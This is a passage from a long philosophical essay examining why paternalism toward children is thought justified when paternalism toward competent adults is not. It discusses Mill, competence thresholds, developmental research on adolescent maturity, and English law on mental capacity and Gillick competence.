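# Why paternalism over children is thought justified when paternalism over adults is not

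## What paternalism is and what a justification of it must show

Paternalism is interference with a person against or regardless of her will, for her own good. Most people accept it over children and reject it over competent adults, but philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say why. Tamar Schapiro gives an example in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003). A father is putting his two-year-old daughter to bed and asks which pajamas she would like. She wants the purple ones with the bunnies, which are too thin for a cold night. He explains this, and if she still refuses to change her mind, he makes her wear a warmer pair. Few people would think he had wronged her. Suppose the same man fails to talk his wife out of wearing uncomfortable pajamas and tries to force her into different ones. She would rightly object that he was treating her like a child.

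The father's gentleness matters less than it seems to, because he was ready to overrule the girl if his argument didn't persuade her. In Schapiro's terms, her opinion has "consultative" but not "authoritative" force, meaning it is a proposal that an adult still has to ratify. Adults may refuse even help they badly need. An injured man may refuse the treatment that would save his life, and a woman who cannot read may decline lessons, but a child goes to school whether she likes it or not. Schapiro calls this outlook toward children "the paternalistic attitude" and asks what could entitle adults to it, given that sex, religion and social background are no basis for ranking people.

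### Interference, will and good

Kalle Grill's *Paternalism towards Children* (2018) divides paternalism into three components: interference, disregard for the person's will, and a benevolent reason. The pajamas case has all three. Philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as each.

Compulsion is plainly interference. Most writers now also count withholding information from someone or treating an unconscious patient, and some count nudges, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Grill adds that closing an option can harm a person even if the option is worthless to them. A man with no interest in smoking, for example, still has a complaint if somebody stops him from smoking for his own good. This matters for children because adults forbid them to do many things they cannot do anyway.

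Some hold that the interference must go against what the person wants, others that it need only disregard what she wants. Jessica Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, repeats the case of a doctor who fears that a patient will refuse surgery and so operates before she wakes. The patient has not refused, and might even have agreed, but the definition includes the words "or regardless of" to cover cases like this, where the doctor acts without asking her. The benevolent reason can take many forms, and it may appeal to the person's own view of what is good for her. Forcing someone to do what she thinks best but lacks the willpower to do is also paternalism.

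The best-known definitions differ over what makes an act paternalistic. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1971), defined it roughly as interference with a person's liberty of action, justified by reasons that refer only to the good of the person coerced. His later entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, defines it more broadly as interference with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, by someone who acts only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. This definition covers lies as well as force, and it depends on the interferer's belief rather than on the reasons that would justify the act.

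Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher, drops interference from the definition. Begon describes his view as follows: A treats B paternalistically when A tries to improve B's good in some decision because of a negative judgment about B's ability to handle that decision well, assuming B has the relevant information. Quong's example is refusing to lend someone £50 for fear that he will spend it on heroin. The lender judges the borrower unfit to manage his own affairs, though he takes nothing from the borrower and blocks nothing the borrower had a right to.

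How we define paternalism affects whether paternalism over children seems to need a justification. If paternalism is wrong because it insults people by judging them unable to decide for themselves, a two-year-old who cannot judge the risk from cold weather may have no complaint. But if the problem is lost liberty, she loses some just as an adult would, and that loss needs a justification. A definition based on interference is the safer starting point because it leaves open whether paternalism over children is justified.

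### The unsafe bridge

Much paternalism looks harmless because the person did not really choose what she was about to do. John Stuart Mill's example, in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer or a passer-by may seize him and turn him back. Mill sees no real infringement of liberty in this, since the man "does not desire to fall into the river". If there is only a danger that the bridge will give way, others may warn him but must then let him cross, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes an exception, in a parenthesis, for anyone who is a child, delirious or too agitated to reflect.

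Seizing the man who does not know about the bridge is soft paternalism: interfering with a choice that is not really voluntary, for instance because the person is mistaken about a fact. Holding him back after he has understood the warning is hard paternalism: interfering with a choice that is informed and voluntary. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the man speaks only Japanese, so that shouting is no use. A soft paternalist would stop him for long enough to find out whether he knows, and if he knows and wants to die, would let him proceed. Joel Feinberg, the most important defender of Mill's position in the twentieth century, thought that only hard paternalism was paternalism proper. A choice made in ignorance or under coercion, he wrote, is "as alien to [us] as the choices of someone else". (Some writers use "soft" for helping people to reach goals they already have. Feinberg's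 sense is the standard one in philosophy.)

Grill argues that not all paternalism over children is soft, using Feinberg's own list of what makes a choice less than voluntary: a lack of basic competence, coercion, manipulation, ignorance, and temporary distortions such as fatigue or drugs. The first applies to infants, but Feinberg does not seem to have meant it for older children. Fatigue, drugs and time pressure affect adults at least as much as children. Adults do coerce and manipulate children more than each other, but partly because they already think they are entitled to. Children also know less, but they choose about simpler things, such as what to play and with whom, while adults make decisions about stocks and diagnoses. The girl with the bunny pajamas has heard that they are thin. She may not have taken this in at two, but she would have at eight, and a father who still insisted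 would then be overruling an informed choice.

Begon reports that critics fault soft paternalism for allowing both too much interference and too little. Few decisions are fully voluntary, so it could permit a great deal of interference, including stopping people merely to check whether their choices are voluntary. But once a choice is voluntary enough, the soft paternalist has no reason to prevent suicide, heroin use or a slavery contract. In both cases, a lot depends on the line between "just voluntary enough" and "not quite", and nobody has found an easy way to draw it.

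### Mill's principle and the people he left out

In *On Liberty*, Mill defends the principle that society may coerce a person only in order to prevent harm to others. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not ..." Others may reason or plead with him, but they may not force him. In the next paragraph, Mill exempts children from this principle. "We are not speaking of children", he writes, nor of anyone below the legal age of adulthood, because people who still need others to take care of them need protection from their own actions as well as from outside injury.

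Mill also sets aside, "for the same reason" as children, what he calls "backward states of society", in which a whole people is supposedly still in its minority. He holds that despotism over "barbarians" is legitimate provided that the ruler aims to improve them and succeeds. This ought to worry anyone looking for a reason to overrule children, because the reason Mill offers for children also covers the adults of entire societies.

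Mill resisted that move for adults in his own society. He imagines an objector who asks why society should protect children against themselves but not adults who are equally incapable of self-government. He answers that society has had the whole of their childhood to make people capable of rational conduct, and has itself to blame if it lets many of them grow up "mere children". This is a little evasive, because society may well be at fault for an adult's condition, but that does not make him any better at running his life. Mill is firmer about proposals to limit the number of beer-houses to keep workers from temptation. He writes in *On Liberty* that such a rule suits only a society that openly treats the labouring classes "as children or savages". He adds that nobody who values freedom would agree to it unless every effort to educate these classes for freedom had failed and it had been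 proved that they could only be governed as children. Mill therefore states a condition for governing adults as children, though he thought it absurdly far from being met.

Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reads Mill as placing the burden of proof on whoever objects to interfering with a child, but on whoever interferes with an adult of sound mind. Grill disagrees. In his view, paternalism towards a child needs justification just as much as paternalism towards an adult, but the justification is available more often because children are typically less prudent and interference tends to harm them less. Grill's view is more demanding, and it has the advantage that a parent cannot justify interfering just by pointing to the child's age.

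### What is wrong with overruling an adult

One objection to paternalism is that other people judge a person's good worse than she does. Mill argues that, apart from those with a strong personal attachment to her, nobody cares about her well-being nearly as much as she does, and nobody knows her feelings and circumstances nearly as well. Society has to act on general presumptions, which may be false and may be misapplied even when they are true. When the public interferes in purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place".

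Dworkin points out that an argument of this kind can support only a presumption against interfering, not the absolute ban that Mill wanted. He also quotes an early critic, James Fitzjames Stephen, who saw no proof that most adults understand their own interests so well. The objection to paternalism depends on who is likely to know better. This favors interfering with a toddler, and it would favor interfering with an adult too if the person interfering did know better and could be relied on to act on that knowledge.

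It also explains the wife's complaint rather badly. Her husband is attached to her, knows her habits, and may be right about the pajamas. In *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, Andreas Bengtson and Søren Flinch Midtgaard argue that neither beneficence nor better knowledge of the other person can support the common belief that paternalism is less wrong between people who are close. If they are right, there must be something wrong with paternalism besides poor judgment.

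When overruling an adult is wrong even though the person doing it judges well, the usual explanation is that it denies she is an equal. Dworkin finds this idea in Mill, alongside the argument about knowledge. Stephen Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, argues for it with an example about broccoli. Parents may give a small child's protests against eating it little or no weight in themselves, though they should consider how unpleasant the meal will be for her. When the daughter comes home in middle age, even urging her to eat it over her protests would be objectionable. The parents might be right that she would be better off eating it, even after taking into account how much deciding for herself contributes to her well-being. But they fail to recognize her authority to demand, within limits, that others let her make her own choices. Jonathan Parry gives the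 idea a new form in *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026). He proposes that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, similar to the right each of us has to control how others may use our body or property.

In Quong's version, acting on the judgment that an adult cannot effectively pursue his own good denies his moral status as a free and equal citizen. Jonathan Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, replies that equal moral status does not mean equal skill at choosing. If the judgment is well supported, it is hard to see how acting on it could be wrong merely because of its content, and someone can think a friend is making a mistake without thinking that she lacks the power to choose. Paternalism may lower a person's social status, because other people may come to think less of her, but Turner treats that as a risk that depends on circumstances.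 This is a good reply to Quong, but it is weaker against Darwall, who locates the wrong in setting aside the woman's authority over her own life, whatever anyone believes about her abilities.

But Darwall gives that authority to people who have matured, and Parry gives his right to the competent. The objection from standing explains the wife's complaint but presupposes that the daughter does not yet have something the wife has. A justification of paternalism over children must identify what the daughter lacks.

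### Four questions to put to any ground

A ground is a reason offered to justify paternalism over some class of people. Four grounds dominate the debate about children. The first, the appeal to incompetence, is that children choose too badly. The second, the appeal to the lack of a settled will, is that they have no stable standpoint that would make their choices their own. The third, interest protection, is the child's present and future welfare. The fourth, the caretaker thesis, is that adults may decide as the child would if she were competent, for the sake of the self-determining adult she will become.

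Schapiro asks that a ground for paternalism over children justify the general practice, not every single act. A teacher's choice of reading stands even if a student had a better one in mind, because by joining the class, the student agreed to let the teacher decide. Children never agreed to let adults decide for them, so the ground has to give adults the authority that consent gives the teacher.

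A justification of paternalism over children but not adults must identify a difference between them. A need for help is not such a difference. Howard Cohen, a defender of equal rights for children, observed that adults who do not understand a contract or an investment hire an adviser, whose advice they are free to ignore. He proposed that children have agents on the same terms. A proposed justification can also fail by exempting a sensible twelve-year-old while covering an adult who never plans ahead. Sarah Conly, who defends coercive paternalism, welcomes extending paternalism to adults. She argues that they are not much more rational than children and that we should treat them more as we treat children.

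A justification of paternalism must also show who may interfere. A father may make his daughter put on a coat, but a stranger at the bus stop should not, even in the same cold. Schapiro takes the basic issue to be the authority of adults as a class over children as a class, and treats the special authority of parents as a further question about how adults divide that authority among themselves. When the person overruled is an adult, being close to them may even make interference harder to justify. Turner thinks the state has an advantage over a friend because it acts at a distance and through general rules, so long as those who govern do not look down on the people they govern. If knowing better were the only justification, authority would belong to whoever knows best, who need not be a parent or the state.

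A justification of paternalism must also show how much interference it permits. Schapiro's father lets his daughter choose among the warm pajamas and tries persuasion before force. The passer-by at the bridge may use only enough force to get a warning across. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. One man jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground, while another jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. A reason to restrain the first man may not be a reason to restrain the second. Dworkin suggests that parents are limited in a different way, by what the child will later come to see as right.

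A justification of paternalism over children must also show when it should end. Mill holds that compelling people for their own good must stop as soon as conviction and persuasion can guide them to their own improvement. Nearly everyone meets this fixed standard. Grill doubts that autonomy peaks at the age of majority, since people are probably more autonomous at thirty, and the gap in foresight between fifteen and twenty may be no larger than the gap between twenty and thirty-five. Much depends on whether the justification sets a standard for the child to meet or compares the child's choices with someone else's. If the authority lasts until the child chooses well enough, it will end at some point in an ordinary life. If it lasts for as long as somebody else would choose better, it may never end, and it applies to a wife as well as a daughter.

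## Incompetence: judging whether a person chooses well enough to be left alone

Most people would say that the two-year-old in the bunny pajamas lacks good judgment. She cannot tell what a cold night will do to her, but her mother can. John Locke gave this thought its classic form in the *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). "We are born free, as we are born rational", he wrote, though at first we can use neither our freedom nor our reason, and we gain the use of both together as we grow older.

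Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, uses the term "Standard View" for the view that age matters only because competence tends to come with it. Competence here means the ability to make and carry out a decision well enough to meet some standard. Franklin-Hall quotes David Archard, a philosopher of childhood, who thinks that denying people rights merely because they are young would be as arbitrary as denying people rights because they are short. For Archard, the practice can be excused, if at all, only because young people usually lack some relevant competence.

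Locke and Mill had different kinds of competence in mind. Locke argued mainly on moral grounds that a child should not have full freedom until he can recognize other people's rights and his own duties to them. Although this seems to protect other people more than the child, Franklin-Hall replies that it is good for the child too, since nobody can live well without being able to live with others under common rules. Mill's argument was about welfare. Adults are usually the best judges of their own good, and they gain something from using their judgment even when they use it badly. Children know little of the world or of themselves, so they have more to gain from someone else's decisions.

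Geoffrey Scarre argued in 1980, as Grill reports it, that children cannot make systematic plans for their own future, and that this makes them irrational enough, as a class, to justify a general regime of paternalism. Grill responds with an imaginary adult who, perhaps because of a medical condition, drifts from one absorbing interest to the next and never thinks of himself as shaping a life. Grill thinks we should still respect this man's will, and that lacking a life plan therefore cannot be what disqualifies a child. I suspect most readers would agree that the example works only if the man is coping. If he kept forgetting to eat, many people would want to step in. Grill is probably right that planning is the wrong test, but a defender of Scarre could fall back on the simpler test of whether a person manages to look after himself.

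### Deciding and carrying out a decision

People fail to look after themselves in two different ways, which Godwin (2020) separates in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism* with a story about a town. An official has compelling evidence that three townspeople, A, B and C, will develop type 2 diabetes if they keep eating so much sugar. He can issue an injunction that requires a person to agree to a new diet, and he can add a person to a database of customers to whom merchants may not sell sugary food. Either measure would humiliate the person.

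A believes that diet has nothing to do with diabetes, and the official's evidence does not change A's mind. B studies the same evidence, agrees to change, and then keeps giving in to temptation. C agrees to change and does. An injunction might help A. It would be pointless for B, who has already agreed to change, but the database might help B a lot. Neither measure would help C, and both would do some harm, so the official has no paternalistic reason to use either on C.

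B could ask to go into the database, and then there would be no paternalism. But B might refuse, since someone can think a decision correct and still object to the steps that would make her stick to it.

The story shows how competence protects a person from paternalism. On Godwin's account, paternalism must at least do the person more good than harm, and force is itself a harm. A small fine for not wearing a seat belt easily passes this test, but prison for failing to learn a useless skill does not. Because C is competent, C gets the benefit without help, so force would only do harm. Typical adults are in C's position much more often than typical children are, so we should expect to find good reasons for overruling children more often.

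But C's defense is specific to sugar. It would not help A to be a good driver, or B to have excellent judgment about investments. Godwin gives a second case, in which two adults, Abby and Betsy, and two children, Cathy and Dorothy, all follow the same unhealthy diet. An educational web page would change what Betsy and Dorothy eat. Abby and Cathy would ignore it and change their diets only if mildly coerced. Anyone who cared solely about competence would give Betsy and Dorothy the web page and treat Abby exactly as they treat Cathy. Godwin expects many people to think instead that it is permissible to coerce one or both of the children but neither of the adults. Their opinion would depend on age, even though they know who has self-control and who doesn't.

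### The infected foot

In Godwin's hardest case, two patients, aged 12 and 42, have identical foot infections. Each has a 50% chance of survival with antibiotics alone and a 99% chance with amputation. The physician recommends amputation, but both reply that they understand the risk and would rather take their chances than lose the foot. Questioning shows that both have basic numeracy, know what death is, and know that people live fairly normal lives with a prosthetic foot. Neither has a special athletic or professional reason to keep the foot. The physician tells both patients that this is a poor choice, but he tells the 42-year-old that it is his to make and the 12-year-old that, since she is a child, he has no duty to respect it.

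The child may ask why. The physician can't justify the difference by saying that adults know how to advance their own interests, because he thinks this adult has just failed to do so. The 42-year-old is surely better at many things, such as signing leases and choosing insurance, but none of that ability improved this decision. The 12-year-old also does well in many other situations. She keeps out of traffic and, unlike some adults, avoids cigarettes.

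If the physician knew only the two patients' ages, a general difference in ability would give him reason to guess that the adult was more likely to have thought the matter through. Once he has questioned them both, he has better evidence than an average. A defender of the Standard View can still reply that no interview detects everything. Perhaps a 12-year-old's horror of losing a foot is more likely to fade within a week, in which case age is still useful evidence. That seems fair, but it makes age one clue among several. If a 42-year-old's family reported that he constantly made rash decisions and regretted them, the physician would have a similar clue, and he would still let the man refuse.

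Another reply is that the child has more to lose. If she could otherwise expect 70 more years and the adult 40, amputation would add about 34 years to her life on average and about 20 to his, though she would also spend longer without the foot. But this difference has nothing to do with competence. It also exists between an otherwise healthy 20-year-old and an otherwise healthy 60-year-old, and hospitals do not amputate a 20-year-old's foot against her will.

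Darwall replies that an adult has authority over his own life whether or not he decides well. I think this describes how we treat adults more accurately than the other replies do. Godwin notes that the right to refuse treatment comes into play when patients reject what medical experts think essential to their health, so it can hardly rest on a belief that adults choose best. But anyone who accepts Darwall's reply gives up the claim that the quality of the decision is what counts. They must then explain why a certain amount of general competence gives a person authority over even her worst decisions, and why 12-year-olds have less than that amount.

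### When children reach adult levels

How competent children are is partly a question for psychologists, whose results are mixed. Godwin reports a 2005 experiment in which Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff described future situations to children aged three, four and five and asked which item would meet a bodily need there. Of the three-year-olds, 74% chose correctly, as did 91% of the four-year-olds and 97% of the five-year-olds. Nearly all the four- and five-year-olds explained their choice by describing how they expected things to be later. So only very young children are completely unable to think about their future interests.

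Children can choose the right object in laboratory tests of foresight at around four, but Ayson and Atance (2024), in *Children's mental time travel into the future*, write that such tests reveal little about how children use foresight in daily life. They had the mothers of 12 children, some aged three or four and others six or seven, report for a week on what their children said about the future. The children announced what they wanted or intended to do, asked what was going to happen, and connected what they were doing now with the future. The sample is too small to establish at what age foresight is good enough for any particular purpose, but it suggests that young children think about the future without an experimenter prompting them.

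Locke's kind of competence, the ability to reason about right and wrong, has an older research tradition. Lawrence Kohlberg described six stages of moral development, which start with reward and punishment, move to pleasing others and keeping the rules, and end with principles a person holds for herself. He, Anne Colby and other colleagues followed a group of subjects for 20 years and published the results in 1983. According to Godwin, only 62% had reached the fourth stage, respect for law and fixed rules, by the age of 36. Fewer than 10% ever reached the fifth. Nobody reached the sixth, and the researchers dropped it. Psychologists have since moved on from Kohlberg's stages, but a test that excludes teenagers for not reasoning from principles of their own would also exclude nearly all of the adults in the study.

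For decisions about one's own good, the research on self-control is more useful. The review *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* describes an early study of more than 900 people aged 10 to 30. Memory and logical reasoning matured by 16, but self-control and thinking ahead did not fully mature until the twenties, especially when peers were around. Icenogle and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*, repeated the comparison with 5,227 people of the same ages in 11 countries. Reasoning again reached adult levels at around 16, but psychosocial maturity did so only after 18, a difference they call a "maturity gap". They recommend one legal age for matters that people can think over and a later one for matters that depend heavily on self-restraint.

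This fits Godwin's town rather well. A typical 16-year-old is more like B, who follows the evidence and eats the cake anyway, than like A, who can't follow it. If so, the Standard View gives a poor reason for overruling a 16-year-old's considered refusal of surgery and a better one for keeping her out of a car full of friends at midnight. If the child in Godwin's example were 16 instead of 12, the physician would still have to answer her, and her reasoning would be quite ordinary for her age, though a skeptic might call it unusual at 12.

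The newest large study gives somewhat more support for drawing the line at 18. Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues (2023), in *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood*, combined four datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. They studied executive function, the skills that let someone hold a goal in mind and resist distractions and impulses. It improved quickly between 10 and 15, more slowly after that, and settled at adult levels between 18 and 20.

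Growing up may not only improve mental skills but also change how they relate to one another. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function* followed Chinese adolescents between the ages of 10 and 18. From about 11, resisting impulses, switching between tasks and updating one's memory behaved as three separate skills. From about 15, the first two merged into one. A 14-year-old who does as well as an adult on a test of one of these skills may therefore do worse on a test of another than we would expect.

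In all these figures, "adult level" means the level of the average adult, which nobody has shown to be good enough for any particular decision. It is not the peak either. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage*, another review, puts the peak of people's cognitive abilities in their thirties or possibly later. Scores also overlap a great deal between age groups. A group of 14-year-olds can score lower on average than a group of 30-year-olds even though many of the 14-year-olds score higher than many of the adults. This overlap matters at least as much as the average in justifying paternalism over a particular child.

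### Where to put the threshold

A threshold is a level of competence above which a person is entitled to decide for herself, even if others would decide much better. John Rawls used one when he wrote that people who meet "a certain minimum" are entitled to equal liberty, although the ability he had in mind was a sense of justice. If differences in average competence were enough to justify paternalism, then, as Godwin points out, any group that chose better than typical adults could claim authority over them. A threshold is attractive because it blocks that claim. It would also let the physician tell the 12-year-old that the adult is above the threshold and the child is below it.

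If the standard of competence is low enough that nearly every adult meets it, a great many children meet it too. Grill cites research in which seven-year-olds could take in political information and use it independently, and eleven-year-olds had as good a political vocabulary as many adults. He thinks most children's wills work much as adults' do from about age seven, even if what they want is often shortsighted. Feinberg, who reserved full protection from paternalism for competent adults, thought that people acquire many or most of their rights to liberty by "ten or twelve".

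Suppose instead that the threshold for competence is high. Feinberg held that a 15-year-old cannot voluntarily invest in real estate, because he does not yet have a "full visceral appreciation" of what an irrevocable deal will mean over a lifetime. Grill plausibly calls this an impossibly high standard, since many people sign 30-year mortgages without any visceral appreciation of what the debt will mean decades later.

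Franklin-Hall thinks that many apparently normal adults will fail any test of competence that most adolescents fail, since adults also take foolish risks, act on passion and overlook consequences. Adults are not good judges of probability or of how strongly they will feel about things in the future. Franklin-Hall also cites a study suggesting that adolescents are more averse to risk than young adults are.

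One could object that a threshold can be reasonable even if many people fall just above or below it. The eyesight standard for driving is reasonable because driving requires a certain level of vision, even though plenty of people only just pass or fail. Other decisions could likewise require a certain level of competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* suggests that young people should acquire different rights at different ages, because marrying, voting and opening a bank account call for different degrees of maturity. It adds that these rights should be consistent, so a state should not, for example, forbid a young person to refuse medical treatment while permitting her to choose to die in its army.

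A threshold set by the demands of the task is the most defensible kind, and it can justify a lot of paternalism over children. But it applies equally to everyone who attempts the task. An adult with very poor eyesight, for example, may not drive. If deciding about amputation requires understanding probability, death and prosthetics, the 12-year-old in Godwin's case has that understanding. If it requires something more, some 42-year-olds will lack it, and their refusals will be open to the same challenge as hers.

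Even a well-placed threshold would leave much of what adults do to adolescents unexplained. When an adult behaves irrationally, we may stop her from hurting herself, and usually only if she would thank us in a clearer moment. We don't make her take classes to improve her character. Franklin-Hall points out that parents and schools try to give young people far more than the minimum needed to live independently, and that the law supports this by denying adolescents a home of their own and limiting their freedom to work and make contracts. Incompetence does not explain why a 16-year-old who can already run a modest life still has to answer to her parents.

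### Age as a convenient proxy

Age may matter only as the most practical sign of competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends an age limit along these lines. Someone who is 18 years and one month old differs very little from someone who is 17 years and 11 months old, but any age limit will separate people who are nearly alike. The alternative is to test everyone, which would be a vast undertaking. People would disagree about what to test, the test might be biased against some group, and officials might abuse their power to grant or withhold basic rights. In an earlier article, Godwin argued that the state ought to bear these burdens because denying someone rights by mistake is so serious.

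Age is an imperfect proxy for competence. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* followed 141 children through three rounds of testing between the ages of 11 and 18. Measures of impulse control, risky decision-making and emotional processing predicted a child's age to within about ten months, with a correlation of 0.71. This is a strong relationship for psychology, but age and test performance still share only about half of their variation. Physical maturity doesn't seem to be a better guide. In that study, boys who were far along in puberty were less mature cognitively than other boys their age, whereas *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* found that adolescents with more mature skeletons had better working memory and processing speed than others their age.

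A legislature may well have to rely on a proxy like age, because it knows nothing about individual children, and a rough rule that everyone understands may cause less injustice than an elaborate one. But most paternalism over children doesn't come from legislatures. A mother who has lived with her son for 14 years has little need to judge him by his age, because she knows whether he can be trusted with a train ticket. The same goes for Godwin's physician, who has just questioned the patient.

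Godwin also doubts that convenience is the real reason for using age. Governments assess people individually when they want to, for instance before letting them drive or putting an elderly adult under guardianship. Adults as a class also do badly in some areas. Most people who lose weight by dieting regain it, which suggests that the typical overweight adult who wants to be thinner is unable to carry out that decision. If group averages were what mattered, this would be a case for controlling adults' meals. Few people would tolerate that, although a parent deciding what a child eats is a standard example of justified paternalism.

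Suppose someone found a more accurate sign of competence than age, and using it would mean more paternalism over adults and less over teenagers. Godwin expects that many people would object, which would mean they were not using age as a proxy for competence.

In 2009 a 13-year-old Dutch girl, Laura Dekker, planned to become the youngest person to sail around the world alone. A legal case followed, and she succeeded in January 2012. Anderson and Claassen (2012), in *Sailing Alone*, use her story to ask whether society should stop precocious teenagers from taking risks that it would have to let adults take. It is very hard to claim that she was less competent to sail around the world than the average adult, who would struggle to sail out of the harbor. Her success doesn't prove that the risk was sensible, though, because foolish risks sometimes turn out well.

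### Borrowing competence from an adviser

In *Equal Rights for Children* (1980), Howard Cohen accepts that children lack some of the competence they need but denies that adults should therefore decide for them. He proposes giving children agents, as adults have lawyers, so that they can "borrow the capacities of others".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that if the child has to follow the advice, the adviser is making the decision, which is paternalism again. If she may ignore it, she can still do whatever she likes, so the adviser makes no difference. Saying that she will follow only good advice doesn't help, because a child who can tell good advice from bad could have advised herself.

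That last step is too quick, because recognizing good advice is often much easier than producing it. A patient who couldn't diagnose her own illness may still be able to tell a careful doctor from a careless one and follow the careful one's explanation. If that were impossible, lawyers and doctors would be no use to adults either. Cohen's proposal seems quite promising for a child of 12 or so whose main trouble is that she doesn't know enough.

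An adviser helps much less with the other problems. Townsperson A already has an adviser, the official, and does not believe him. B believes him and buys the sweets anyway. Someone like B needs a restraint, such as a lock on the cupboard, which an adviser can only recommend. If Icenogle and colleagues are right, older teenagers tend to need this kind of restraint. Some might consent in advance to a parent holding the car keys, but others won't.

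In *Special Agents* (2002), Robert Noggle compares parents to fiduciaries, people such as lawyers whom we trust to act for us because they can do something we can't. A child lacks many abilities at once, so it is natural to think that she relies on her parents for more than a client relies on a lawyer for. This is an attractive account of what parents are for, but a child can't dismiss her father as a client can dismiss her lawyer. The comparison explains why he should use his abilities for her benefit, but not why his decision should prevail when she disagrees, which a defence of paternalism has to explain.

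The encyclopedia's entry presents a related suggestion, that children are incompetent partly because adults never let them practice. On this view, a child of a certain age may reason as well as an adult and lack only experience, because other people make her decisions. Laura Purdy argued the opposite in 1992, that people acquire the traits they need for a good adult life through control and discipline, and that children with adult rights would not acquire them. Both could easily be true of different decisions. A child can safely learn to handle pocket money by wasting some of it, but learning to handle traffic by making mistakes is too dangerous. Where practice is safe, a child's incompetence is a weak argument for never letting her try.

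### The same standard for children and adults

The appeal to incompetence justifies a good deal. It supports the father who puts his two-year-old in warm pajamas, because she can't yet connect thin cloth with a cold night and wearing the warmer pair hardly burdens her. It also supports interfering with young children many times a day and with adults only occasionally, since young children are far more often in the position of A or B. Infants are an even easier case because they can't tell anyone what they want. Whoever looks after them has to decide without knowing their will, as a hospital does with an unconscious patient of 40.

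Incompetence doesn't justify a lower standard for overruling children than for overruling adults. If mild coercion is justified for Cathy, a child who can't control her diet, it is also justified for Abby, an adult who can't control hers, unless coercion would harm Abby more. Godwin still thinks some paternalism toward adults is justifiable, such as taking a gun away from someone who is about to kill himself on impulse. Godwin asks only that the same reasoning apply in every case, which could mean overruling adults more, as Conly recommends, or overruling older children less.

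Most people want to do neither. They would still let the 42-year-old refuse the operation, although they agree with the physician that he is making a mistake, so his freedom to refuse can't rest on how well he chooses. If the 12-year-old lacks that freedom, she must be missing something other than good judgment. Schapiro thinks the difference is that a child's choices, good or bad, are not yet fully her own.

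## How courts and doctors test capacity in minors and adults

The law of England and Wales would support both answers Godwin's physician gave about the infected feet. An adult's refusal of treatment is final unless he lacks capacity, the legal term for competence to make a particular decision. A judge can overrule a minor (anyone under 18) even after finding that she fully understands the decision.

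### The test for adults

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, doctors and judges start by assuming that a person has capacity, and anyone who claims otherwise has to show it. They must also take all practicable steps to help the person decide, such as using simpler words or waiting until a sedative wears off, before concluding that he can't. They may not treat someone as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision".

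The test always concerns one decision at one time. A man with dementia may be able to decide where to live but not whether to sell his house, and someone delirious at night may have capacity again by morning. Section 2 of the Act also requires that the person be unable to decide because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. A stubborn or superstitious man without such an impairment or disturbance has capacity, however badly he chooses. Age alone does not establish incapacity.

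Under section 3, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it in deciding, and communicate the decision, even if only by blinking. The relevant information includes the likely consequences of choosing either way or of not choosing at all. A person who can't do one of these four things, even with help, lacks capacity for that decision, and others make it in her best interests.

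Courts and doctors have the most trouble judging whether a patient can weigh information. A patient with severe anorexia may be able to repeat everything her doctors have told her about starvation and still be unable to let it affect her choice. But a doctor who thinks a refusal is irrational may be tempted to conclude that the patient can't have weighed the facts. The rule that an unwise decision doesn't by itself show incapacity is meant to prevent this.

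A case from 1993, before the Act, shows how much freedom this leaves adults. C was a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, who believed that he had had a great international career in medicine. He had a gangrenous foot, and a surgeon put his chance of survival without amputation at about 15%, but C refused the operation. Mr Justice Thorpe found that C had understood the advice, believed it and weighed it in his own way. He barred the hospital from amputating without C's written consent, and C survived and kept his foot.

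Lord Donaldson, then the senior judge of the Court of Appeal, had stated the principle a year earlier in *Re T*, where a woman had refused a blood transfusion under her mother's influence. *Pater Knows Best*, an article on treatment decisions for infants, quotes him as saying that an adult's right to choose exists whether the reasons for the choice are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent".

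Philosophers use "competence" to mean the ability both to make a decision and to carry it out, but the Act's test covers only the first. B, the townsperson who agrees to give up sugar and then keeps eating it, would pass easily. So the legal threshold for adults is low, and many teenagers could reach it.

### Gillick and the child who understands

In 1980 the British health department advised doctors that they could, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, a mother of five daughters, asked the courts to declare this advice unlawful. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against her by three votes to two in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985).

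Lord Fraser thought it "verging on the absurd" to hold that a 15-year-old could not consent to having a broken arm set. Lord Scarman argued, as a general principle, that parents have rights over a child because they have a duty to protect her, and that they keep those rights only as long as she needs protection. Their right to decide about her treatment ends when she has enough understanding and intelligence "to understand fully what is proposed". Lawyers call a child who meets this standard "Gillick competent".

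The standard for minors may be harder to meet than the one for adults. Lord Scarman wrote that before prescribing contraception to a girl, a doctor must be satisfied that she can appraise the moral and family questions, especially her relationship with her parents, as well as the emotional effects of pregnancy and the risks to her health. A doctor prescribing the pill to a 30-year-old woman does not have to check that she has considered her relationship with her parents.

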